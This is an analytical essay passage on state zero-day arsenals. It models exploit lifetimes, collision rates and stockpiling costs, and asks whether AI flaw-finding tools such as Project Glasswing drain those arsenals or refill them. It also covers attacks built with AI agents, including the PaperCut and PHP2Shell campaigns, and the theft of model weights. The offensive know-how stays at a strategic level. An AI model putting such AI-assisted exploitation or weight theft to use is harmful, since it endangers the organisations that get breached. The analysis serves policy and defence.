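Exploits can also fail together. One Shadow Brokers release, in August 2016, contained 15 exploits, according to Healey. Several were dated 2013 and used flaws that were still not public three years later, and the leak exposed all of those flaws at once. Ablon and Bogart write that after researchers learned that Stuxnet had used font-handling flaws, so many of them looked for similar flaws that they practically wiped out the class. Three of BUSBY's exploits turned out to use the same vulnerability, so its count had been wrong from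 the start, but BUSBY realised this only when someone else's discovery became public.

The average share of exploits still working doesn't show the risk of losing many at once. Suppose the larger arsenal also faces a 10 percent chance each year that a leak or mitigation will destroy half of it. The expected share of a list still working after six months falls only from 93 percent to 91 percent, but there is about a 5 percent chance that the event will happen in those six months and leave less than half of the list working. Updating the list every nine months would be adequate in most years, but too infrequent in a year when such an event occurs.

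### When the supply changes

The number of exploits a state adds to its stock each year can change suddenly, because it depends partly on policy. Healey estimates that the US government kept dozens of new zero-days a year until 2014, when the White House took control of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and fewer than ten a year afterwards. He put the total stock in the dozens in 2016 and thought it could hardly be much above 50 or 60.

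That estimate depends heavily on λ. Suppose the government kept 36 zero-days a year for 13 years and then five a year for three years. With Healey's half-life, the stock would have been about 52 when the policy changed and 13 three years later. With Ablon and Bogart's rate, it would have been about 210 and then 150. So when exploits have a shorter average life, a list of them goes out of date faster, and so does a total after a change in supply.

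A sudden increase also disappears faster from the smaller arsenal. The AI models in the Windows study found 146 distinct zero-days, but only as crashes, not working exploits. If Westland turned 50 of them into exploits at once, the smaller arsenal would jump from 10 to 60 and fall back to 17 within a year. The larger one would grow from 138 to 188 and still hold 181 a year later.

Governments also give up some exploits voluntarily by disclosing the vulnerabilities they rely on. The US government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, ten of which had been through its review process before, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. It had presumably kept those ten at first. Since it did not say how many vulnerabilities it kept that year, outsiders can't calculate r or λ for its stock.

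### What the count includes

The model treats all exploits as equal, but their prices differ widely. Ablon and Bogart report that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, while a rare full chain for the iPhone might approach $1 million. Suppose Westland holds nine exploits worth $75,000 each and an iPhone chain worth $1 million. Losing any one makes the list 10 percent wrong, but losing the iPhone chain removes about 60 percent of the arsenal's value, while losing a cheap exploit removes less than 5 percent. Price is only a rough guide to military usefulness. If Eastland's army doesn't use iPhones, the cheap exploits might matter more in a war.

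Whether an exploit counts as lost also depends on the target, so the same stock of exploits can have a high λ against Eastland's defence ministry and a low λ against its water utilities.

On the same day in March 2016, BUSBY could have truthfully declared a total of 66, 79 or 100 exploits, depending on which ones it counted. Of the 207 exploits in its files, 66 used secret flaws in products that vendors still maintained. Adding the 13 for unmaintained products makes 79, and adding the 21 that worked only on older versions makes 100.

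## The view that AI will empty zero-day arsenals

In the model of Westland's stock, the number of exploits settles at the number added each year, r, divided by the loss rate, λ. AI tools that find flaws could change both. If Norwell uses one to search DocketBox, it will fix some flaws that Westland already exploits, which raises λ, and others that Westland would have found later, which lowers r. Suppose λ doubles from 0.145 to 0.29 and r falls from 20 to 10. Westland's stock would shrink from 138 exploits to about 34, and a list of them would be 10 percent wrong after a little over four months instead of nine.

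Some people expect both changes to go much further, until attackers have almost no zero-days left. Their argument depends on how much of the world's code each side searches.

### From sparse to dense searching

Skilled people take a long time to find flaws by hand, and there is far more code than they can read. Attackers and defenders have therefore each examined only a small part of it, usually a different part. This sparse searching favours attackers, because defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers are using. It would also explain why Ablon and Bogart found such a low collision rate.

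Fuzzing, an earlier kind of automation, did little to change this. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Someone has to build a test set-up for each part of the program, so fuzzers have never reached much of the code in many important projects, and attackers can look for flaws there. An AI model can read almost any source code with little preparation, which makes dense searching possible for the first time.

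Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws. The attacker finds a share *a* of them, and the defender finds and fixes a share *d*. If the two searches are independent, the attacker is left with

1,000 × a × (1 − d)

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 47.5 |
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 80% | 80% | 160 |
| 95% | 95% | 47.5 |
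| 99% | 99% | 9.9 |

If a defender goes from finding 5 percent of flaws to finding 80 percent while the attacker doesn't improve, the attacker loses most of its stock. But if both sides improve equally, the attacker's stock grows at first, and it falls below its starting size only when each side finds more than 95 percent of the flaws. To empty an arsenal when both sides have better tools, defenders therefore also have to search more thoroughly than attackers, search earlier, or find the same flaws attackers do.

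The last condition can matter a great deal. If both sides find 80 percent of the flaws, the attacker keeps none if they find the same ones, and 200 if it finds every flaw the defender missed. Two sides that run the same AI model on the same code would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Westland would then have a reason to search differently from everyone else.

Searching earlier matters because fixes take time. If Westland searches first and finds 80 percent of the flaws, it can use those 800 until Norwell's patches start to arrive. If Norwell searches each version before releasing it, Westland can never use the flaws Norwell finds. Many people who are optimistic about the long run therefore still expect a few dangerous years while defenders work through old code already in use.

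Optimists add that most severe flaws are easy to recognise once somebody reads the right code. The likely exceptions are use-after-free mistakes, errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Memory tagging blocks many use-after-free attacks on the newest phones, so hardening may protect against some of the flaws that models miss. One guess is that AI models and earlier tools have already found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed, in which case no later model will find as many again. Nobody can check that guess without knowing how many flaws remain.

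### What the searches have found

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

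Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found far fewer in version 148, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. By comparison, Herr and colleagues' entire dataset for studying rediscovery contained 472 Firefox flaws, though most of their data covered only the more severe ones.

At Microsoft, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint in April. In May, a manager told engineers that the model was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt (2026). A state might well hold exploits for SharePoint, since several groups attacked it through a single flaw in 2025.

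The totals have since grown much larger. Anthropic said in October that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. The company had rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical so far, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some of its partners answered the survey behind these figures.

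Other companies' models can do similar work. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable to Mythos Preview, and that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. AI had also found twelve new flaws in the OpenSSL encryption library by February, before Glasswing began, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026).

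This helps defenders who are not among Anthropic's partners, but Westland can use the same models. The world may therefore be closer to the table's rows where both sides improve than to the row where only the defender does. Glasswing's partners had a head start of uncertain length, and its value depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

Even a state that finds flaws as fast as its rivals may not be able to keep its exploits for as long. IT Brief New Zealand argues that when many parties can search large programs at machine speed, someone else may soon find a flaw that its holder could once have kept secret for months. This gives holders a reason to use their exploits sooner, as Axelrod and Iliev also reasoned.

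### Findings and fixes

Westland loses nothing when Anthropic finds a flaw, only when someone fixes it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings in open-source software, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of it. (VulnCheck is a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks on them.)

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
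|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

By November, developers had fixed only about 0.6 percent of the findings, which Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, calls a staggering failure. Suppose Westland holds 50 of the 1,000 flaws, and defenders find 80 percent of the 1,000 but fix 0.6 percent of what they find. Westland would still have 49.8 on average. If defenders fixed half of what they found, it would have 30.

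The figure of 217 is too low for the whole project, though. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. The ledger covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned, so it also omits most of the work partners such as Microsoft did on their own products. Large vendors have been issuing unprecedented numbers of patches, which Schneier on Security (2026) describes as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

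Many open-source developers could not have fixed the flaws because nobody had told them. As of June, Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of its findings to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). People had to check each finding before reporting it. In a passage that *Project Glasswing* reproduces, Anthropic describes the human capacity to check flaws, report them and produce patches as the bottleneck. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the low number of patches "weird" and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its data without releasing the details.

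The delay also creates a new risk. A list of thousands of real, unfixed flaws is worth stealing because the thief would not have to search for them. In this way Anthropic's backlog resembles the stockpiles that critics of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process worry about, although Anthropic intends to get the flaws fixed and most of them would probably make poor exploits.

The jump in duplicates better supports the view that arsenals will empty. Garrity had warned in September that the longer findings waited, the more likely someone else was to find and fix the same flaws. If that happened, the duplicates are collisions, and any state that held exploits for those flaws has lost them too. The duplicates make up 4.4 percent of all findings, and nearly all entered the ledger within eight weeks, while Ablon and Bogart's collision rate was 5.7 percent for a whole year. But Anthropic updates the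 ledger in large, infrequent batches, so the duplicates may have built up over a longer time. Some may also be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice.

Garrity also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, and infers that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. Two in 442 is 0.45 percent, close to the roughly 0.5 percent of all published vulnerabilities that appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The comparison is only approximate because the two lists use different criteria, but it suggests that these flaws are fairly ordinary and not necessarily the ones a state would have stockpiled.

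### What happened with curl

In October Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service for open-source projects, which leaves more of the checking to their maintainers. One of the first public tests was on curl, a data-transfer program that runs on an enormous number of devices. Of 34 published reports about curl, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. The other nine were still undecided when VulnCheck counted them.

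The maintainers had therefore accepted six of the 25 reports they had assessed, or 24 percent, while Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2 percent of its checked findings are real. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because a report can describe a genuine mistake that the maintainers do not regard as a security problem. The sample is also small, with only 25 reports about one program. But if other projects reject reports at a similar rate, the large totals greatly overstate how many useful flaws AI has taken away from attackers.

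The curl result could mean that the model is poor at finding serious flaws. It could also mean that curl has few left, because Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, and many outside researchers have been looking for them since the 1990s. In that case, curl is an early example of what optimists expect to happen to other software. The model's success with Firefox and SharePoint makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

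### Automated patching

If human work is the bottleneck, AI could also write the patches. The US defence research agency DARPA has run two contests for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The first was the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes current tools as well beyond anything that competed there. The second was the AI Cyber Challenge. In its final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers in real programs and patched 43 of them. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a service that looks for flaws and tests patches for them.

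Contest organizers can quickly check whether a patch blocks a planted flaw. Norwell also has to know whether a patch will break the link to the transport ministry's archive, as its first DocketBox patch did, and whether it introduces another flaw. The Hacker News cites findings by the software company 1Password and the security company Veracode that AI-written patches can create new security risks. Someone has to review these patches, which takes less time than writing them but is still a bottleneck.

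Finished patches then have to reach the systems that need them. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, dismissed the hope that AI would let everyone patch before attackers could act. "We suck at patching," he told a conference, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Matthew Green's argument about government hacking

In August 2026 Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor at Johns Hopkins University, applied the optimistic view to governments. Police and intelligence agencies often buy hacking tools because encryption stops them from reading suspects' phones. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) summarises Green's argument that this market can exist only while exploitable flaws remain to be found. If technology companies use AI to search their products continuously for flaws, the supply could shrink without any improvement in encryption.

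Green expects major pieces of software to run out of remotely exploitable flaws within about two years. He welcomes the improvement in security, but This Week in Security highlights his warning that governments may make a new push for backdoors, which are ways in that companies deliberately build into their products. During earlier disputes over encryption, agencies could often hack a phone instead, so a backdoor was less urgent. If they could no longer do that, they would press companies and legislators much harder. Foreign spies could then try to find or steal access to any backdoor that resulted, just as ordinary flaws were becoming scarce.

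A backdoor would not expire like an exploit, because the vendor would know about it and keep it working through every update. It would also be available mainly to governments with power over the vendor. If Norwell is an Eastland company, Eastland's government can demand a backdoor into DocketBox, but Westland's can't. A shortage of flaws could therefore help the few countries whose companies make most of the world's software, even if every country lost its zero-days.

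Green's prediction is more plausible for phones than for software in general. Apple and Google control the operating systems, can afford to search them repeatedly, and change the lowest layers of code less often than most companies change their applications. But phones still had exploitable flaws in late 2026, as Calif's iPhone attacks show. The prediction concerns only flaws that attackers can exploit remotely. Running out of those would not stop an agency that physically has the phone or tricks its owner into giving up a password.

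### Whether the flaws are running out

Anthropic's ledger grew by about 3,100 findings between its launch in May and 8 September, and by about 11,800 in the next eight weeks. This growth is weak evidence of whether any particular program is running out of flaws, because Anthropic may be scanning more programs.

Repeated searches of the same program are more informative. Firefox is the clearest case so far, and it is evidence that one thorough search isn't enough. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in the browser, which Opus 4.6 had searched two versions earlier. Some may have been found because the later search was longer or more expensive, and a few may have been introduced since the earlier one. The rest suggest that a better model can find flaws an older one missed, and the next model might find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

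A method that ecologists use to count fish could help settle the matter by estimating how many flaws remain. Suppose one search of DocketBox finds 80 flaws, and a second, independent search of the same version finds 50, including 40 of the first 80. The first search found 80 percent of what the second one found, so it probably found about 80 percent of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together the searches found 90, so about ten remain. If a third search then found 50 flaws that were nearly all new, the estimate would be far too low. AI models with similar training probably miss similar flaws, which would make the method underestimate how many are left. A state that searches in unusual ways could still find the flaws those models miss.

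Schneier on Security predicted in September that the number of vulnerabilities would keep rising as AI systems improved, then fall as the systems ran out of flaws to find. It gave no date for the peak and said its height and the speed of the decline were unknown. The rising totals fit this prediction, but they fit an endless supply of flaws equally well.

Programmers also keep adding flaws, and AI now helps them write code faster. Veracode found that about 44 percent of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk, according to The Hacker News. If Norwell uses AI to write three times as much code, and each line is half as likely to contain a flaw, DocketBox will gain 50 percent more new flaws a year than before. A search that caught 80 percent of these flaws before release would more than make up for the increase, leaving only 30 percent as many as before. But Norwell would have to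 search every release, and do it about as well as Westland.

Many vendors won't manage that. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, chosen because so many people depend on their software. Norwell, which sells one program to government offices, might not have been among them. If Westland searches DocketBox with a capable AI model and Norwell doesn't, Westland will find most of DocketBox's flaws and lose few of them to collisions. AI could then leave a state with almost no exploits for Firefox but more than it can use for DocketBox.

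## The view that AI refills arsenals faster than patches empty them

If AI gives Westland more DocketBox exploits than it can use, it matters less that each one expires quickly. People who expect AI to refill arsenals accept that it raises the loss rate, λ, but think it will raise the number of new exploits a year, r, by a larger factor. Suppose the average life of an exploit falls from 6.9 years to six months, and r rises from 20 to 400. Westland's steady stock then grows from 138 exploits to 200, even though it loses 400 a year.

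Westland might not want a stock that large. If it can build an exploit whenever it needs one, it could hold fewer than before and still be more dangerous.

### Building exploits on demand

Keeping an exploit ready costs money because the owner has to replace it each time it expires. If an exploit costs c to build, Westland spends about λc a year on replacements. Waiting until it needs the exploit has a cost too. Suppose the need arises u times a year, finding a flaw and building the exploit takes b days, and each day of delay costs Westland D. Building on demand is cheaper when

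λc > uDb

The table assumes that the need arises once every five years and that a day's delay costs $10,000.

| | λ | Cost to build | Days to build | Yearly cost of keeping one ready | Yearly cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.145 | $100,000 | 42 | $14,500 | $84,000 | Keep one ready |
| Exploits expire faster | 2 | $100,000 | 42 | $200,000 | $84,000 | Build on demand |
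| They also cost less | 2 | $20,000 | 42 | $40,000 | $84,000 | Keep one ready |
| They also take less time | 2 | $20,000 | 2 | $40,000 | $4,000 | Build on demand |

Lower costs alone make stockpiling exploits more attractive, since replacements are cheaper. Building exploits on demand makes more sense when they expire quickly or when AI can build them quickly, so how fast AI writes exploits matters more to this choice than the price.

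For some targets, even a two-day wait is too long. If a day's delay in a war cost Westland $1 million, waiting would cost $400,000 a year on the figures in the last row, so Westland should keep an exploit ready. A search can also fail, or produce an exploit that doesn't work on the ministry's set-up. A sensible state would probably keep a few exploits for its most urgent targets and rely on its researchers and AI models for the rest.

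### How a fix helps attackers

Attackers can locate the DocketBox flaw by comparing the program before and after Norwell's patch. Working out what the change meant used to require a skilled person and often took days. An AI model can analyze the change much faster and help attackers write an exploit for systems that don't have the patch yet.

This means that defenders' own work can supply attackers. If vendors release f serious fixes a day, the ministry takes L days to install each one, and Westland needs b days to build an exploit from a fix, the number Westland can use against the ministry at any time is about

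f(L − b)

as long as L is greater than b. Suppose vendors release ten such fixes a month and the ministry takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's data. If Westland needs 22 days, BUSBY's median development time, it has about seven usable n-day exploits. If AI cuts that to one day, it has 14, and if AI also doubles the number of fixes, it has 28. A better-run ministry that patches within a week was safe from Westland's n-days when they took 22 days to build, but would now face about four. These are upper limits, since many fixes never lead to a reliable exploit.

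Attackers may be able to find a flaw without seeing its patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. He found that his AI agents could locate a flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Open-source developers usually discuss a flaw in secret, under an embargo, while they prepare the fix. The programmer Simon Willison commented that such fast discovery looks incompatible with that practice.

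Rumours can also help defenders. An investigator at the ministry who knows roughly how Westland got in could use an AI model to find the flaw and warn Norwell. Westland's exploit would then be less likely to keep working after it is used.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut the time it gives vendors before it publishes a flaw's details to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Vendors have taken a median of more than three months to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative. Secret exploits for the same flaws will expire sooner if vendors speed up, but if they don't, attackers will get details of flaws that have no patch.

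### AI exploit writing

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so these exploits alone could not have taken over someone's computer. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview pick 40 promising candidates from 100 known flaws in the core of Linux and try to write exploits that gave a user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. These results are direct evidence that AI can speed up turning known flaws into exploits, at least in a laboratory.

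The first confirmed example from a real attacker came in May 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a criminal group had used AI to build a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit, partly because the code contained a severity score that the model had made up.

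The criminals planned to attack many systems, but their mistakes in implementing the exploit probably got in the way. Google told the vendor, which released a patch. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* claims only that the company's discovery may have prevented the attack. The case shows that criminals can get a zero-day from an AI model, though the zero-day may not be very good. Outsiders will also tend to underestimate AI's role, since a more careful group would have removed the made-up score.

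The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that the same Google research described state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to look for vulnerabilities. This is evidence that the groups are trying, but it doesn't show how many working exploits they gained.

### Google's figures for 2026

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which examines the wider pattern. Public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). By 13 November the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double 2025's total (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*).

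Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 212, an increase of two-thirds. Exploitation is growing quickly, but more slowly than disclosure. The analysts attribute the increase to attackers rapidly building exploits for high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days."

If the analysts are right, AI has so far added more n-day exploits than secret ones to the supply. But the figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. The analysts say only that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and published details than to discover new flaws. A handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, also accounted for many of the disclosures.

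In one of Google's examples, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software without human help. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. The attackers' speed doesn't prove that they also used AI, since BUSBY's developers finished almost a third of their exploits within a week, years before such AI tools existed.

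Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws AI found let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. States prize such flaws, which is a reason to doubt VulnCheck's suggestion that AI mostly finds ordinary ones. The finding also supports the view that AI drains arsenals, because public searches that find the flaws attackers want are more likely to find flaws that states already hold.

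Patching has also become harder. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its regular July update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches for flaws that Mythos had found. Hendrix and Faler also list outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking systems. If organisations respond by testing each patch for longer, L rises and attackers get more time to use their n-day exploits.

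### The PaperCut attacks

PaperCut, which makes print management software, released emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting together to take over PaperCut servers. On 31 August an attacker began using AI to develop and test exploits for the same flaws, according to SC Media.

According to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, the attacker then practised in a private laboratory that contained the vulnerable software before using hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 servers. GreyNoise traced the servers to 395 organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside OpenAI's Codex software for coding agents, so the attacker didn't need a restricted model such as Mythos Preview.

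Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* adds evidence from files the attacker had left exposed online. They show the attacker using AI to help research the flaws, write the exploits, choose targets, analyse failures and change the code before trying again. This is the clearest case of an attacker using AI to help produce exploits on demand, because the work started after the patch and soon led to a working campaign.

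But these accounts give no evidence that AI found the flaws, and someone had exploited them before this attacker started. The attacks also worked only on unpatched servers. The number of victims does not prove that AI was necessary, since WannaCry spread far more widely without it. AI probably contributed mainly labour. The PaperCut agents could help a single attacker work out why an attempt had failed and adjust the next one, whereas WannaCry repeated one method everywhere.

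### The PHP attacks

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its developers learned of two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The flaws affected versions going back to PHP 5.4, which came out in 2012. The developers released patches on 21 October.

Attacks began before the patches, but observers differ on how long before. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the opening of Amazon's report, which dates the first attempt on Amazon's decoy servers to 17 October, four days before the patches. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached its decoys about 16 hours before the patches. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) puts the earliest related activity on its sensors at a little over five hours before. A statistic such as Mandiant's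 time-to-exploit would be −4 days with Amazon's data and close to zero with GreyNoise's.

OffSeq reports that the flaws leaked before the patches came out, which is enough to explain the attackers' four-day head start without AI. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches were released. Those attackers could have learned of the flaws from the leak, the patches or both.

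Most attempts also failed. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that none had succeeded by 23 October and that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts and only two confirmed successes, both from the same address and against servers GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. Counting attempts would therefore greatly exaggerate how many attackers had a usable exploit.

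At least one group did much better. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker used an exploit chain built with AI assistance to gain full control of 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government. This is better evidence for AI's importance than the early attempts, because AI apparently helped with the difficult part, making the exploit work outside a laboratory.

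A state that had secretly held an exploit for these flaws would have been unable to use it on any patched server, while hundreds of other attackers were learning about the same flaws. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Some of those versions no longer get official updates, so an exploit could keep working against them for years.

### The half-day

Sellers of exploits have begun to account for the risk that AI will soon find the same flaws. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who runs the New York security firm Margin Research, calls exploits that face this risk "half-days". A half-day is technically a zero-day, because the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, but AI models search the affected product so heavily that the exploit's owner should expect it to have a short life. D'Antoine describes it as already "halfway to n" before anyone has found it.

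Whether an exploit counts as a half-day depends on the product as well as the flaw. An exploit for Firefox could be a half-day, while one for DocketBox might still be a zero-day if nobody else is looking for bugs in it. D'Antoine expects the most popular products to be affected most, partly because leading exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and train models on the targets they know best.

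Buyers pay for a zero-day because they believe only they and the seller know about it. If a working exploit is worth $10,000 a month to Westland, its total value, ignoring interest, is about $828,000 with an average life of 6.9 years and $60,000 with an average life of six months. Westland would still want the shorter-lived exploit, but mainly for an operation it could start soon.

D'Antoine describes further risks for a buyer. A rival may have bought or found the same exploit, or a researcher may have exposed the flaw by using someone else's AI model to find it. Some buyers may also think they can produce everything they need with AI and stop paying outside suppliers. D'Antoine thinks the market could quickly swing between too many exploits and too few, depending on the product and on which AI models are publicly available.

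The idea fits both views of AI, because a half-day expires quickly, as the draining view predicts, but may also be quick to replace. D'Antoine thinks human researchers will become more important, which would limit how far states can automate that replacement. Margin Research employs such researchers, so it has an interest in this being true, but Calif's account of breaking Apple's memory defence also gives the prediction some support.

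### Whether the VEP can cope

More discoveries also mean more decisions about which flaws to keep. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that because AI will find so many vulnerabilities, the US government needs to change how it retains flaws for offensive operations and should move beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Daniel is the former White House official who published the list of questions that guides the process.

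If US agencies used AI to find thousands of flaws a year, officials could not deliberate at length over whether to disclose each one. They would need rules that settle most cases automatically, such as disclosing any flaw that a widely available model can find.

The half-day also changes whether Westland should disclose a flaw. If the flaw could do Westland ten times as much harm in enemy hands as the exploit is worth, Westland should disclose it once the enemy has more than a 10 percent chance of finding it. Doubling Ablon and Bogart's collision rate would change that decision from secrecy to disclosure. Westland also gives up less by disclosing if it can build another exploit within days.

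Patches also help attackers, so a government that cleared out its stock of flaws might do better to disclose them at a pace vendors and users can manage, starting with those others are most likely to find.

### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence from 2026 is stronger for a growing supply of n-day exploits than for a growing supply of zero-days. Anthropic's tests and the PaperCut attacks both started with known flaws, and Google's analysts saw no flood of zero-days. The criminal exploit from May shows that AI can supply zero-days too, but one case is little evidence of how many. AI is probably adding exploits faster than patches remove them for a state that wants to attack poorly patched systems. It is much less clear whether the same is true for a state that needs secret exploits against well-defended phones.

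The two views may also describe different periods. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects, like many of the optimists, that AI will make code harder to exploit than ever after a dangerous transition. Arsenals could therefore grow for a few years before they shrink.

Four measurements would help to settle the matter, though the first two are less decisive than they look.

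| Measurement | If AI is draining arsenals | If AI is refilling them |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Rises | Also rises |
| Exploit lifetime | Falls | Also falls |
| Price per month of working life | Rises | Falls |
| Zero-day attacks | Become fewer | Hold steady or become more common |

Collision rates and exploit lifetimes can be used to estimate λ, which both sides already expect to rise, but not r. They would still show how much faster states have to find new exploits to keep their stocks the same size. An agency could estimate its own collision rate by running public AI models on the products it has exploits for and counting how many of the flaws in its arsenal they find. Outsiders would need someone to repeat Ablon and Bogart's study with a private collection of exploits from 2026.

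Prices would be better evidence about supply, but only if adjusted for how long exploits last. Suppose the price of an exploit falls from $100,000 to $50,000 while its average life falls from 6.9 years to six months. Each month of access now costs about $8,300 instead of $1,200, even though the exploit's price has halved. That increase would suggest scarcity, while a fall in the monthly cost would suggest that AI was making exploits plentiful.

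The share of attacks that use zero-days could mislead in a similar way. If AI makes n-day exploits easy to build, n-day attacks will multiply and the zero-day share will fall, even if states hold more zero-days than ever. The number of zero-day attacks is therefore a more useful measure, but it varies from year to year. Google's yearly count ranged from 78 to 100 between 2023 and 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, so 80 or 100 in 2026 would be within the usual range. A fall to 40 would support the draining view, unless attackers had become better at hiding.

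## Why AI capabilities spread instead of expiring

When a patch breaks an exploit, any AI model that helped write the exploit still works, and its owner can use the model to look for another flaw. Suppose Larkmere, an Eastland company, trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in programs like DocketBox. Norwell can patch DocketBox if Westland's exploit becomes public, but there is nothing to patch when the world learns what Larkmere's model can do, because the model's ability doesn't depend on one mistake in someone else's product. Westland would also learn that such a model is possible, which is useful to know before spending heavily to build one.

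Westland's main worry about its exploit is losing it. Larkmere's main worry about its model is that someone else will get one like it.

### How a capability reaches a rival

Westland could start with what Larkmere publishes. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), written mostly by Google researchers, described the transformer, and other companies used that design for their own language models. A demonstration can help even if the method stays secret. In 2024 OpenAI showed with its o1 model that training a model to reason at length greatly improved its answers to hard problems. OpenAI didn't publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek worked one out and published it with its R1 model in January 2025.

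DeepSeek also released R1's model weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. The 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which would fit on a portable drive or take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If DeepSeek withdrew the weights, existing copies would still work.

If Larkmere keeps its weights private, Westland could try to steal them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about two weeks. The leaker was probably someone with approved access, and a well-guarded model would be much harder to copy. But if Westland used an exploit to get into Larkmere's network and copy the weights, they would still work even if the exploit failed the next day.

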